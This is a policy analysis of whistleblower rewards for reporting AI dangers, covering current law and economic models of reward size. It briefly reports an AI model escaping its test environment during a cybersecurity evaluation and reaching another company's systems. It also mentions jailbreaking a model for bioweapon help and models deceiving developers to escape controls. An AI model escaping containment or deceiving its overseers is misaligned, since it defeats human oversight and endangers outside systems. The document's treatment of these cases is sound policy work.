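# How large should rewards be for reporting dangerous AI behaviour and safety violations?

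## What would a reward for reporting AI dangers pay for, and does one exist?

A whistleblower is an insider (an employee, former employee or contractor) who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Many governments try to protect whistleblowers, and some also pay them a reward, usually a percentage of the penalty (the fine, damages or settlement that the company pays). The United States pays rewards for reports of securities fraud, tax evasion and overcharging of the government. No government appears to have a whistleblower reward programme for AI. People who work on AI whistleblowing have focused mostly on protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and have given little attention to rewards.

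Most of the people who would report these dangers work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Whether to pay them, and how much, depends a good deal on what they report.

### What there is to report

Sometimes a company breaks a law or a promise. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks in which they commit to run certain tests and to add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous enough. For example, a developer might commit to extra security for any model that can help design a pathogen, find that its newest model can, and release it with the old safeguards because a competitor is about to launch. This is now illegal in California, where the state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but in many other places it only breaks a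 promise.

A dangerous capability that the company conceals is harder to classify, because the company may not have broken any law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal think tank, gives the example of a model that very effectively helps someone make a bioweapon after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its refusals). Internal tests reveal this, but the company deploys the model anyway. Unless some law forbids the release, the employee who ran the tests has no violation to report, despite the danger.

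A reward could also pay for reports of lapses, such as a skipped test, a test cut from a week to two days, or a monitoring tool that someone switched off and forgot. Most lapses do no harm, so they are hard to price. In 2026 an OpenAI model used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. They think it unclear whether current law would protect that person. It is just as unclear how much the warning would have been worth, because if OpenAI had fixed the problem in time, nobody would have seen the break-out.

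Insiders learn of such things first because companies test their models before release, on systems that outsiders cannot reach, and then choose which results to publish. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that employees can detect risks significantly better than a regulator could, because AI develops so fast and so few outsiders understand it. It cites a figure from other industries, where whistleblowing surfaces 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. Fraud leaves a trail of money, so the figure may not carry over to AI. But AI regulators do depend heavily on what companies tell them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. Few people besides insiders would know if that evidence left something out.

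Some well-placed witnesses are not on the developer's payroll at all. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point to researchers at independent organisations who test models before release. These researchers may notice that a developer reported only the flattering results, or set up a test so that it would understate what the model can do. There will soon be more of them: the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. (An outside finder, who discovers a fault in a model without any such access, can sometimes collect a bug bounty from the company.)

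Insiders can also be wrong. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to companies, makes the fair point that an employee with a valid concern may not know what else the company had to consider.

### Protection and reward

Nearly all whistleblower law is about protecting workers from retaliation. Under the usual arrangement LawAI describes, an employer may not fire or otherwise punish a worker for reporting through the proper channels, and a worker who suffers retaliation can sue or complain to an agency and get compensation or the job back. Only a few statutes also pay for the information.

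Compensation for retaliation depends on how the employer reacts, whereas a reward pays for the report itself. For example, an engineer earning $300,000 a year reports a skipped test, loses her job and wins her case two years later. Under a rule of double back pay, she collects about $1.2 million plus interest. If her employer had instead thanked her and run the test, she would have collected nothing, although her report was just as valuable. A reward would pay her in both cases.

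Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A good protection law would have made that money safe from the start, but it would not have paid him anything extra for the warning.

Better legal protection is the right fix for some of the problems that people might hope rewards would solve. Gitau and colleagues report that courts have not settled whether a worker can recover unvested shares as part of back pay, and that a foreign employee who loses the job may lose the right to stay in the country. A large enough reward might persuade someone to take those risks, but it would be an expensive way to fix a gap that a legislature could close by adding a sentence to the law. The argument for rewards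 is stronger where legal protection cannot help, such as when no one will ever hire an engineer again and the engineer cannot prove the reason.

### The law in December 2026

No federal statute specifically protects AI workers who report dangers. The main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, to a manager with authority to act, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. They would need only a reasonable belief that the violation or danger existed, and a confidentiality agreement could not override the protection. A worker alleging retaliation would have to show only that the report was a contributing factor, and could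 then win reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages.

LawAI supports the bill, mainly because it covers dangers that break no law. Gitau and colleagues also support it but object to one phrase, which ties protection for reports of danger to the employer's "failure to appropriately respond". A worker might then have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. A reward for reporting dangers would raise the same problem, because whoever pays it also needs a test for which dangers count.

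Gitau and colleagues list no reward among their remedies. They also note that the bill contains no civil penalties. A reward set as a percentage of the penalty would therefore be zero. They propose fines tied to revenue, but only for retaliation, so a company that built something dangerous and treated its critics well would still owe nothing. Their closest proposal to a reward is that workers who suffer retaliation might have their shares vest early. They compare the incentive this would create to the rewards that the US securities regulator pays.

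In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. Like the original bill, the amendment provides money only to compensate whistleblowers for retaliation. Neither had become law by early December.

A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. It defines safety incidents differently from state law. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy and technology think tank FPF, an event can qualify under the draft even if it caused no harm, but the draft's list of incidents does not include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls.

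California's SB 53 is in force but narrower. Sayidali and colleagues criticise it for protecting safety disclosures only where the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this restriction on who qualifies to late amendments. An engineer on another team who found the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which requires a violation of law. SB 53 offers no reward. Ganz and Koch mention that California gives civil penalties for retaliation to the worker who suffered it, but that money compensates for the retaliation rather than rewarding the disclosure.

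New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model and pays no reward either. Workers in the state rely mainly on section 740 of its Labor Law, which applies to every industry and covers dangers to public health and safety.

The EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025, the first anywhere dedicated to AI. It accepts anonymous reports. The EU's general Whistleblowing Directive requires the bodies that receive reports to acknowledge them within seven days and give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch consider such deadlines important because people who expect nothing to happen tend not to report. Neither the channel nor the directive offers payment.

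Three newer bills in Congress would regulate frontier AI much more heavily. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a revision of a bill announced in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves testing to independent organisations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues, who think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, mention no reward in their comparison. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors'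 announcement of the SAFE AI Act, promises civil penalties and incident reporting but also mentions no reward. These summaries could have left out a short clause on payment, but no sponsor seems to be advertising one.

These bills would still affect how a reward could be funded and how useful it would be. The reward could be a percentage of the civil penalties. A warning would also be more useful to a regulator that could stop a release than to one that could only impose a fine afterwards. But government evaluators inside the companies might find some problems before any employee needed to report them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem.

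### How existing rewards reach AI

An AI insider can already earn a reward in the United States, provided that the danger comes wrapped in some other offence.

The best-known reward programme is run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. According to Debevoise, a person who gives the SEC original, timely and credible information may receive 10 to 30% of the money it collects if the case succeeds and the sanctions exceed $1 million. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, but an employee knows that the last two were released untested. If the SEC establishes that the statement was false and mattered to investors, and collects $20 million, the employee would receive between $2 million and $6 million.

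The reward depends on the false statement. Had the developer never mentioned testing, the employee would probably have earned nothing from the same two models, because silence alone is seldom securities fraud. Someone at a start-up that exaggerates its chatbot's abilities could collect a reward even though the product endangers nobody. AI cases of any sort have been rare so far. As of March 2026, Debevoise had counted one AI-related fraud charge by the SEC under its current chair, although the agency lists AI among its priorities.

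Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which gives its employees more grounds for reporting to the SEC. The agency already had some authority over private companies. In 2024 lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to it arguing that the company's exit agreements broke its rule against contracts that stop people from reporting to it. But a listed company has to file regular reports that describe its main risks, so Anthropic will now make many more formal statements that an insider could show to be false. Its employees also gain the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers people at public companies who report fraud on shareholders. Gitau and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has read that protection to include employees of a public company's contractors, which might help some outside evaluators. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, has been listed since 2004. Listing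 doesn't help an employee who is worried about a dangerous model if the company hasn't lied to investors about it.

Under the False Claims Act, a private person, called the relator, can bring a qui tam suit on the government's behalf against a company that has knowingly made a false claim for public money, and receive a share of what the government recovers. Suppose a federal agency buys a model under a contract that requires a particular security test. If the developer skips the test and bills the agency as though the model had passed, an engineer who knows this could sue. The engineer would have no case under the Act if the developer sold the model only to private customers.

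The Justice Department has two newer programmes. Under a pilot that began in 2024, people who report corporate crimes unknown to the government can receive part of the resulting forfeiture, as long as they took no part in the crime. The second programme, which dates from October 2026, has $25 million to spend and pays up to $30,000 for tips that lead to convictions or enforcement actions (Superville, 2026, *Trump announces $25M federal fraud whistleblower program*). It covers certain health-care offences and fraud on government programmes, and aims to pay a good part of the reward early (Viviani, 2026, *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*). A report that an AI company skipped a safety test would rarely qualify under either programme.

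A bill from October 2026 might come nearer to rewarding reports of AI dangers. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026) describes a bill that would protect people who report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and give them incentives to do so. The FTC has no comprehensive programme of this kind. It enforces consumer protection law, under which a developer's false public claims about its safety testing could count as deception, whether or not the company has shareholders or government contracts. Trahan, one of the three members behind the bill, also sponsors the FRONTIER Act. The bill is not specific to AI, and it would probably still not cover a dangerous capability if the company had told the public nothing false about it.

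### What a reward could be a percentage of

A programme written for AI would need a reward base, the quantity from which the payer calculates the reward. The familiar choice is the penalty, with the reporter receiving a share of what the company pays for its violation. Another is the harm averted, which is how much the report reduces expected loss, whether or not anyone broke a law. The third is the information value, which is how much the report improves the recipient's decision, measured as the expected loss avoided minus the cost of acting.

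## What do economic models of law enforcement say about reward size?

Economists mostly treat rewards as a way to deter violations. In their models, reports are useful because firms that expect to be reported obey the law, so the right reward is the smallest one that makes reports likely enough for firms to comply. Rewards for reporting AI dangers might have other purposes, such as getting hidden faults fixed, but the theory of reward size is most developed for deterrence, where it gives some definite answers.

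### When a firm obeys the law

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in 1968. A firm compares what it gains by breaking the law with what it expects to pay for doing so. If *p* is the chance that the state detects and penalises the violation, *s* is the penalty and *g* is the gain, the firm complies when

*p* × *s* ≥ *g*

For example, suppose a frontier developer would gain $10 million by skipping a month of required tests, and the penalty for skipping them is $50 million. The developer runs the tests if it thinks the chance of detection is at least 20%. (This assumes that the firm is risk neutral, meaning that it minds a one in five chance of losing $50 million exactly as much as a certain loss of $10 million.)

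The state can deter violations by raising either the chance of detection or the penalty. Raising the chance of detection means paying more investigators, while raising the penalty costs almost nothing. For this reason, Becker concluded that the penalty should be as large as the offender can pay (as explained in Polinsky, 1979, *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*). A $500 million penalty with a 2% chance of detection deters the developer just as well as a $50 million penalty with a 20% chance, and requires far fewer investigators.

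### Letting the enforcer keep the penalty

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed leaving much of law enforcement to private enforcers. Whoever caught and convicted an offender would keep the whole penalty, and an enforcer who lost the case would pay the defendant's legal costs. The main attraction was that this would prevent bribery. An inspector on a fixed salary gains little by reporting a violation that would cost the firm $50 million, so a wide range of bribes would leave both better off. An enforcer who would collect the full $50 million has no reason to accept a smaller bribe.

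Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, objected that letting private enforcers keep the penalty would produce too much enforcement. Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm and the state catches one offender in ten. The penalty must then be $100 million for the expected penalty to equal the harm. But private enforcers will spend up to $100 million to win a prize of that size. More of them join in, the chance of detection rises well above one in ten, and society pays for a great deal of investigation that the high penalty was meant to make unnecessary. A public agency can avoid this because it does not have to maximise its income.

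The objection is much weaker for whistleblowers, who usually learn about a violation by doing their jobs. Paying them mostly moves money from one person to another, whereas hiring police uses labour that could have gone to other work. The objection is stronger for outsiders who search for faults. If a government offered $100 million for a dangerous fault in a model, thousands of people might spend months looking for the same one.

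Polinsky found that private enforcement can also produce too little enforcement. Suppose that catching a fifth of violators costs $30 million a year, and that this is enough to make every firm comply. A public agency can justify the expense if it prevents more than $30 million of harm a year. Private enforcers would go bankrupt, because when every firm complies there are no penalties to collect. Polinsky showed that private enforcement is too low when the harm is large and the offender's wealth limits the penalty. The worst AI dangers meet both conditions, since they could do more damage than any developer could pay for.

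He also found that if private enforcers compete and are cheaper than a public agency, the government can get the best result by paying them an amount different from the penalty. Economists have therefore had a theoretical reason to separate the reward from the penalty since the 1970s.

### Givati's model of an employer and an employee

These early models are about professional enforcers. Givati (2016), in *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, asked how much to pay an employee who already knows what happened. Givati (2018), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, applied a simpler version to the American tax and securities programmes.

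The government first sets a reward *R*. An employer then decides whether to break the law for a gain *g*. An employee sees what the employer did and decides whether to report a violation. The employee can make a false report even if the employer obeyed the law, and inside knowledge may make it look credible. The agency investigates and decides whether to impose the penalty *s*. A true report leads to a penalty with probability *t* and a false report with probability *f*, where *t* is larger than *f* because the agency can tell them apart to some extent. The employee receives the reward only if the agency imposes a penalty, but bears the reporting cost *C* regardless.

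For an employee who cares only about money, the condition for reporting a real violation is

*t* × *R* ≥ *C*

A $1 million reward with a 30% chance of success is worth $300,000 on average, so it will persuade someone who expects to lose $200,000 by reporting but not someone who expects to lose $2 million. The government does not know exactly who will report, so Givati writes *w*(*tR*, *C*) for the probability that the employee reports, which rises with the expected reward, *tR*, and falls with the reporting cost, *C*.

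An employer that breaks the law now pays the penalty with probability *t* × *w*(*tR*, *C*). An employer that obeys still pays it with probability *f* × *w*(*fR*, *C*), because of false reports. Only the difference between these probabilities deters anyone, since a firm that will probably be penalised anyway may as well break the law and keep the gain. The smallest reward that deters the employer is the one that satisfies

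*t* × *w*(*tR*, *C*) − *f* × *w*(*fR*, *C*) = *g* / *s*

The right-hand side is the firm's gain as a fraction of the total penalty. The larger this fraction, the larger the reward has to be. Givati illustrates this with American tax law, where a firm caught underpaying by $100 owes the $100 plus another $75 if it committed fraud, or another $20 if it was negligent. The gain is 57% of the total penalty for fraud and 83% of the total penalty for negligence. Because negligence carries a milder penalty, deterring it takes a higher chance of detection, so a report of negligence should earn a larger reward, other things being equal.

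In Givati's model, doubling the penalty lets the government offer a smaller reward, because the firm has more to fear from each report. Existing programmes work in almost the opposite way, since doubling the penalty doubles any reward that is set as a percentage of it.

The equation also implies that no reward can deter a violation if the developer gains more from it than the penalty would take away, because the left-hand side is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1. If a developer gains $50 million by launching two weeks early and the penalty is $1 million, it will launch early even if an employee is certain to report it. A legislature would have to raise the penalty before a reward could deter the early launch.

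A higher reporting cost also calls for a larger reward. Givati suggests paying more to a young employee at a start-up than to a car worker about to retire for the same information, because the young employee has more of a career to lose. Engineers at frontier developers are closer to the start-up employee. Givati found that the SEC's rules let it consider hardship that a whistleblower has suffered. The sixteen factors in the tax agency's rules do not include the reporting cost, the firm's gain or the odds that a report would succeed.

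Those odds matter because an employee who expects the agency to ignore a true report needs a larger reward to make it. More surprisingly, the government should also pay more if false reports are more likely to succeed, at least up to a point. False reports make obeying the law less worthwhile, so the state has to make breaking it riskier, and a larger reward encourages true reports more than false ones. (Models that also let the government vary the standard of proof are more complicated.)

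### A worked example

Suppose that one employee at each firm would know about a violation, and that the cost of reporting it is spread evenly across these employees between zero and $1 million. A tenth of them would then lose less than $100,000 by reporting, and half would lose less than $500,000. The penalty is $20 million, and the firms' gains from breaking the law are spread evenly between zero and $10 million. This example leaves out false reports for now.

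If every true report succeeds and the reward is $200,000, the 20% of employees whose reporting costs are below that amount will report. A firm that breaks the law therefore expects to pay 20% of $20 million, or $4 million. The 40% of firms that would gain less than $4 million by breaking the law comply. The right half of the table repeats the calculation for an agency that acts on only half of the true reports.

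| Reward | Detection if every report succeeds | Firms that comply | Detection if half of reports succeed | Firms that comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 20% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| $500,000 | 50% | 100% | 12.5% | 25% |
| $900,000 | 90% | 100% | 22.5% | 45% |

If the agency is reliable, a $500,000 reward is enough to make every firm comply, so raising it to $900,000 does not increase compliance. This is why Givati looks for the smallest reward that deters violations.

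Halving an agency's success rate on reports cuts detection by three quarters, because fewer people report and a smaller share of their reports succeed. The reward needed for full compliance rises fourfold, to $2 million. A government that wants more reports from AI insiders might do better to hire people who can understand the reports than to raise the reward.

Now suppose that a false report has a 10% chance of success. With a $2 million reward, a false report is worth $200,000 on average, so 20% of employees at law-abiding firms would make one if they cared only about money, and 2% of those firms would pay an undeserved penalty. Compliance falls from 100% to 96%. Raising the reward to $4 million lowers compliance further, to 92%, because every employee who sees a real violation was already willing to report it, so the extra money attracts only false reports.

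### When to pay nothing, or hire inspectors

Givati's 2016 paper shows that as the cost of reporting rises, the best reward rises up to a point and then drops to zero. The same happens as false reports become more likely to succeed.

The drop happens because reports are costly to the people who make them, and society should count that cost even when the government pays them back. If reporting costs in the example ran up to $10 million instead of $1 million, the reward would have to rise from $2 million to $20 million to have the same effect. As before, 20% of employees at law-abiding firms would find a false report worthwhile, but each would lose an average of $1 million in earnings and friendships by making it, instead of $100,000. If reporting costs keep rising, it eventually becomes cheaper for society to let the violation happen. Givati's test for offering any reward is whether the harm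 prevented exceeds the social cost of the false reports.

In Givati's model, the harm a violation causes affects only whether to offer a reward, not how large it should be. A reward will nearly always be worth offering for a violation that could lead to a catastrophe, unless false reports are also extremely damaging, for instance because each one delays the release of a useful model by months.

The main alternative to rewards is inspectors, who use up real resources no matter how honest people are. The social cost of a reward, by contrast, shrinks towards zero as false reports become less likely to succeed. Givati therefore finds that rewards are better than inspectors when the risk of a successful false report is small enough. Inspectors may be better when that risk is large, or when only a very large reward would get anyone to report.

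Suppose that a wrongful penalty costs society $10 million in legal work and delayed products, and that inspectors who would catch violations as often as the $2 million reward does cost $600,000 per firm. If false reports succeed 10% of the time, the reward exposes each law-abiding firm to a 2% chance of a wrongful penalty, which costs society $200,000 on average. The reward is then cheaper than the inspectors. If false reports succeeded 30% of the time, more people would also make them, and the chance of a wrongful penalty would rise to 18%. The average cost would then be $1.8 million per firm, three times the cost of the inspectors.

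Which case AI resembles more probably depends on what is being reported. Givati notes that reports based on spoken testimony are easier to fabricate than those based on hard evidence. A developer's records should show whether it ran a particular test, but an accusation that researchers deliberately made a test too easy is much harder to check because it depends on what they intended.

### Bribes and staged violations

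In Givati's basic model, the employer and employee never make a deal with each other. In practice they might, which puts both a lower and an upper limit on the reward.

If the reward is smaller than the penalty, the firm can pay the employee to keep quiet. With a $20 million penalty and a $2 million reward, any payment between those amounts leaves both of them better off than a successful report would. Becker and Stigler proposed giving the enforcer the whole penalty for this reason. Such a payment need not look like a bribe or be thought of as one. OpenAI in effect offered Daniel Kokotajlo a large sum to keep his criticism of the company to himself, through a promise he refused to sign.

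Landes and Posner point out that bribing one enforcer doesn't protect an offender from the others, unless that enforcer is the only one with the evidence. For example, a developer could hardly bribe all forty people who knew about a skipped test, but it might be able to bribe the only two who had seen an unpublished result.

If the reward is larger than the penalty, the firm and an employee can profit by staging a violation. Suppose that a government pays $3 million for reporting a dangerous lapse because of the harm it might have caused, but the penalty for the lapse is only $1 million. The firm skips a test, a friendly employee reports it, and they share the $2 million difference. Since they control all the evidence, they can make sure that the report succeeds, and they can repeat the scheme the next year.

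Even a reward below the penalty weakens deterrence if the firm can arrange to collect it. With a $20 million penalty and a 30% reward share, a firm with a cooperative employee gets $6 million back and pays only $14 million net. Landes and Posner give a more extreme example, in which a thief steals $10 at a time and faces a 1% chance of being convicted and having to pay $1,000. The expected punishment is $10 per theft, which is just enough to deter him. But if he can always confess just before an enforcer arrives and collect the reward himself, he loses only the $10 he has to return, so his expected punishment falls to ten cents per theft.

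Governments can refuse to pay anyone who took part in the violation, as the Justice Department's pilot does. Landes and Posner doubt that this fully solves the problem, because an offender can hire someone else to make the report. So a reward should normally stay below the penalty, and ideally some way below it. This limit is hard to keep for AI. If reporting costs in the worked example reached $10 million and half of reports succeeded, full compliance would require a $20 million reward, which is the entire penalty. Rewards based on harm averted or information value could also be far larger than the penalty. If there is no violation, there is no penalty, so any reward exceeds the limit.

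### Whether greater harm calls for a greater reward

Givati's result that harm does not affect the size of the reward depends on the government knowing how much the firm gains from the violation, so that it can set the reward just high enough to deter that firm. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, assume instead that the government can't observe the gain, which seems more realistic for a frontier developer deciding whether to skip a test. Each increase in the reward then deters a few more firms, and the value of deterring them depends on the harm they would have done. The best reward therefore rises with harm, and it falls as the penalty rises.

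In De Mot and Mungan's model, larger rewards have the drawback of discouraging firms from hiring. An employer that intends to break the law will turn down a productive applicant if the expected penalty from a future report exceeds the profit the applicant would bring in. De Mot and Mungan admit that they have little direct evidence of this, since employers who did it would hide it. If frontier developers behaved this way, they would probably avoid applicants known to worry about safety, who are the people one would most want working there.

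The best reward balances the violations it deters against the productive workers firms don't hire because of it. In the simplest version, firms' gains and workers' productivity both follow exponential distributions, with many small values and a few very large ones. If the two distributions are the same, the reward should be high enough that a firm breaking the law expects to pay half the harm it causes. With the $20 million penalty and reporting costs of up to $1 million from the worked example, and if every report succeeds, the best reward is $600,000 for a violation that does $24 million of harm and $800,000 for one that does $32 million.

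The best reward rises with the harm until it reaches $1 million, at $40 million of harm. It stops there because $1 million is already enough to persuade every employee to report, so a violation that would do $40 billion of harm calls for the same reward. This seems to me the model's most useful lesson for AI, where the harms people worry about are enormous. Greater harm is a reason to make sure that nearly everyone who knows will report, but the reward needed for that depends on what they would lose by reporting.

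De Mot and Mungan also find that it is better to base the reward on the employee's productivity than on the firm's gain from the violation. More productive employees would get larger rewards, but small enough that hiring them is still profitable. At an AI company, this would mean paying a leading researcher more than a junior one for the same report, which also fits the larger loss the leading researcher risks by reporting.

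### Why people report

Many people report wrongdoing even though they expect to lose by it. *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) compares three possible motives: to clear their conscience, to benefit society, or to hurt their employer. In the model, nobody receives a reward, and the government chooses the size of the penalty and how readily to act on reports.

They find that the best policy depends on which explanation is right. In general, the government should impose less than the largest possible penalty, contrary to Becker's argument, and should not pursue every report, even if doing so is free. For example, a huge penalty and an agency that pursues every report would encourage someone who wants revenge to report things that hardly matter.

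The reward needed also depends on why employees report. Suppose that 20% of the employees in the worked example would report out of conscience, without a reward, and that every report succeeds. The reward needed for full compliance falls from $500,000 to $375,000. This assumes that offering money does not discourage the conscientious employees. Givati mentions survey experiments by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, with more than 2,000 employees, which suggest that rewards can be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already find the violation morally offensive. If the reward made all of the conscientious employees weigh personal gains and losses like everyone else, the reward needed would return to $500,000.

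People who join an AI company because they worry about AI may be unusually likely to report out of conscience. They may also prefer to tell their manager first. (In a model by Iwasaki (2025), raising the reward for reporting to the government at first increases reporting inside the company and later reduces it.)

### A model of bounties for AI regulators

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) applies this kind of model to AI, although the payments it considers go to regulators. It examines how the government should pay private regulators under a proposal called regulatory markets, in which the government licenses the regulators and AI companies have to hire one.

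Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, investing costs 1 unit and gives a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody. Companies see whether their regulator has invested before they decide how to behave. Skipping safety work lets a company develop faster and perhaps win a large prize, but risks a disaster. Each company either always acts safely, always acts unsafely, or acts safely only when its regulator has invested.

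The government can offer regulators a bounty of 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. Alternatively, it can use a "vigilant incentive", paying every regulator 1.2 units and taking the money back from any that misses an unsafe company.

The bounty fails because some companies adapt to their regulator. If the regulator invests, these companies behave safely, so it catches nobody, collects no bounty and loses the 1 unit it invested. If it doesn't invest, it breaks even. A larger bounty would not help, because the regulator would still never collect it. The bounty in this example would be too small even if the companies stayed unsafe, since a 60% chance of 1.2 units is worth only 0.72 units, less than the 1 unit invested.

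Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator that invests keeps the 1.2-unit payment and gains 0.2 units after the cost of investing. One that doesn't invest misses the unsafe companies and has to return the money. So the payment only needs to be slightly larger than the cost of investing.

Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copy whoever is doing best. With bounties, regulators stop investing and the companies behave as if nobody regulated them. With vigilant incentives, many regulators invest in the cases where companies want to rush but society would prefer them to be careful. Companies become safer as a result, but the improvement is incomplete because regulators sometimes become complacent. Vigilant incentives also slow down some companies whose products carry little risk.

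Polinsky found the same problem with private enforcers, whose payments for catching violations stop once the violations do. This is a serious objection to relying on bounties to fund outside auditors, such as those that frontier developers are now supposed to hire. I doubt that it applies much to whistleblowers. An engineer doesn't need a bounty to stay at the company and notice problems, and the company usually can't tell in advance which engineers would report them, so a reward can still deter violations even if nobody has collected it for five years.

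A weakness of the vigilant incentive is that the government has to find out what the regulator missed, which Bova and colleagues accept would require a strong monitoring capacity. Whistleblowers could supply some of that information, so a government might sensibly pay auditors a fee that they can lose and also pay insiders for reports.

### Where AI may not fit the models

All of these models assume a definite violation. In Givati's model, the employer either broke the law or did not, the employee knows which, and the agency can usually work it out. If a concealed capability breaks no law, reporting it cannot lead to a penalty. Even when a law applies, the employee may have seen only one test out of twenty and be honestly mistaken. If the agency were no better than chance at telling true reports from false ones, *t* and *f* would be equal, the two halves of Givati's equation would cancel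 out, and no reward of any size would deter anyone.

The models also assume that someone can estimate the harm. Givati's model uses the estimate only to decide whether a reward is worth offering, so a rough figure may be enough. De Mot and Mungan's model uses it to set the amount, at least until the reward is large enough to persuade everyone to report. For AI, experts might well disagree about the expected harm by a factor of 100. If skipping a test adds a one in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million. If the added chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm is $1 million.

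The state also has to be able to collect the penalty. Becker's argument relies on very large penalties, but a start-up with $50 million in the bank can't pay $500 million. A developer that expects to go bankrupt in any disaster has little reason to fear a larger penalty for causing one. Under a percentage rule, the whistleblower also goes unpaid if the state can't collect. Givati notes that this already happens to people who report tax evasion by firms that turn out to have no money.

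Finally, the employer in these models breaks the law deliberately, for profit. But many AI dangers arise by accident, as when a model develops a dangerous ability or an engineer forgets to switch a monitor back on. Fear of a report might make a company more careful, but there is no deliberate violation to deter. In these cases, a report is valuable mainly because someone can then fix the problem, and a reward based only on deterrence leaves out that value.

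## What happened when the United States paid whistleblowers a share of recoveries?

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. It strengthened the Act in 1986, and in 2010 it created a second large reward programme at the SEC. Since 1986 the two programmes have awarded whistleblowers more than $12 billion. They offer some of the best evidence on whether rewards work in practice, although they deal with fraud, where the harm is mostly financial and a court can calculate it.

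### How a False Claims Act case runs

Under the Act, a company that makes a false claim with reckless disregard for the truth counts as having made it knowingly, so it can't avoid liability by choosing not to check. A company that loses owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim.

Relators have to hire a lawyer, because courts do not let them represent themselves. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the procedure. The relator files the suit in secret, under seal, and gives a copy only to the government. The government has 60 days to investigate, and can ask the court for more time, before it chooses whether to join. If it joins, its own lawyers take over. If it declines, the relator can continue alone, but the government can still step in later and ask the court to dismiss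 the suit, even if the relator objects.

Suppose a hospital chain overbills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, by $10 million. Damages are tripled to $30 million. If the government joins the suit and wins, the whistleblower receives 15 to 25% of this, or $4.5 million to $7.5 million. If the government declines to join and the whistleblower wins, the share rises to 25 to 30%, or $7.5 million to $9 million.

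Most whistleblowers who sue get nothing. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) draws on records of nearly 6,000 completed suits, of which 3,269 concerned health care. Only 35.7% of the health-care suits recovered any money, and the median suit took 2.6 years. When a suit succeeded, the median reward was $250,000, but a few very large rewards raised the average to about $3.6 million.

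A whistleblower's chances of winning a qui tam suit depend heavily on whether the government joins it. Hutt and Dolinsky (2011), in *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, cite official figures up to 2005. The government joined about 23% of suits. Of those, 95% ended in a settlement or winning judgment, compared with 6% of the suits it declined.

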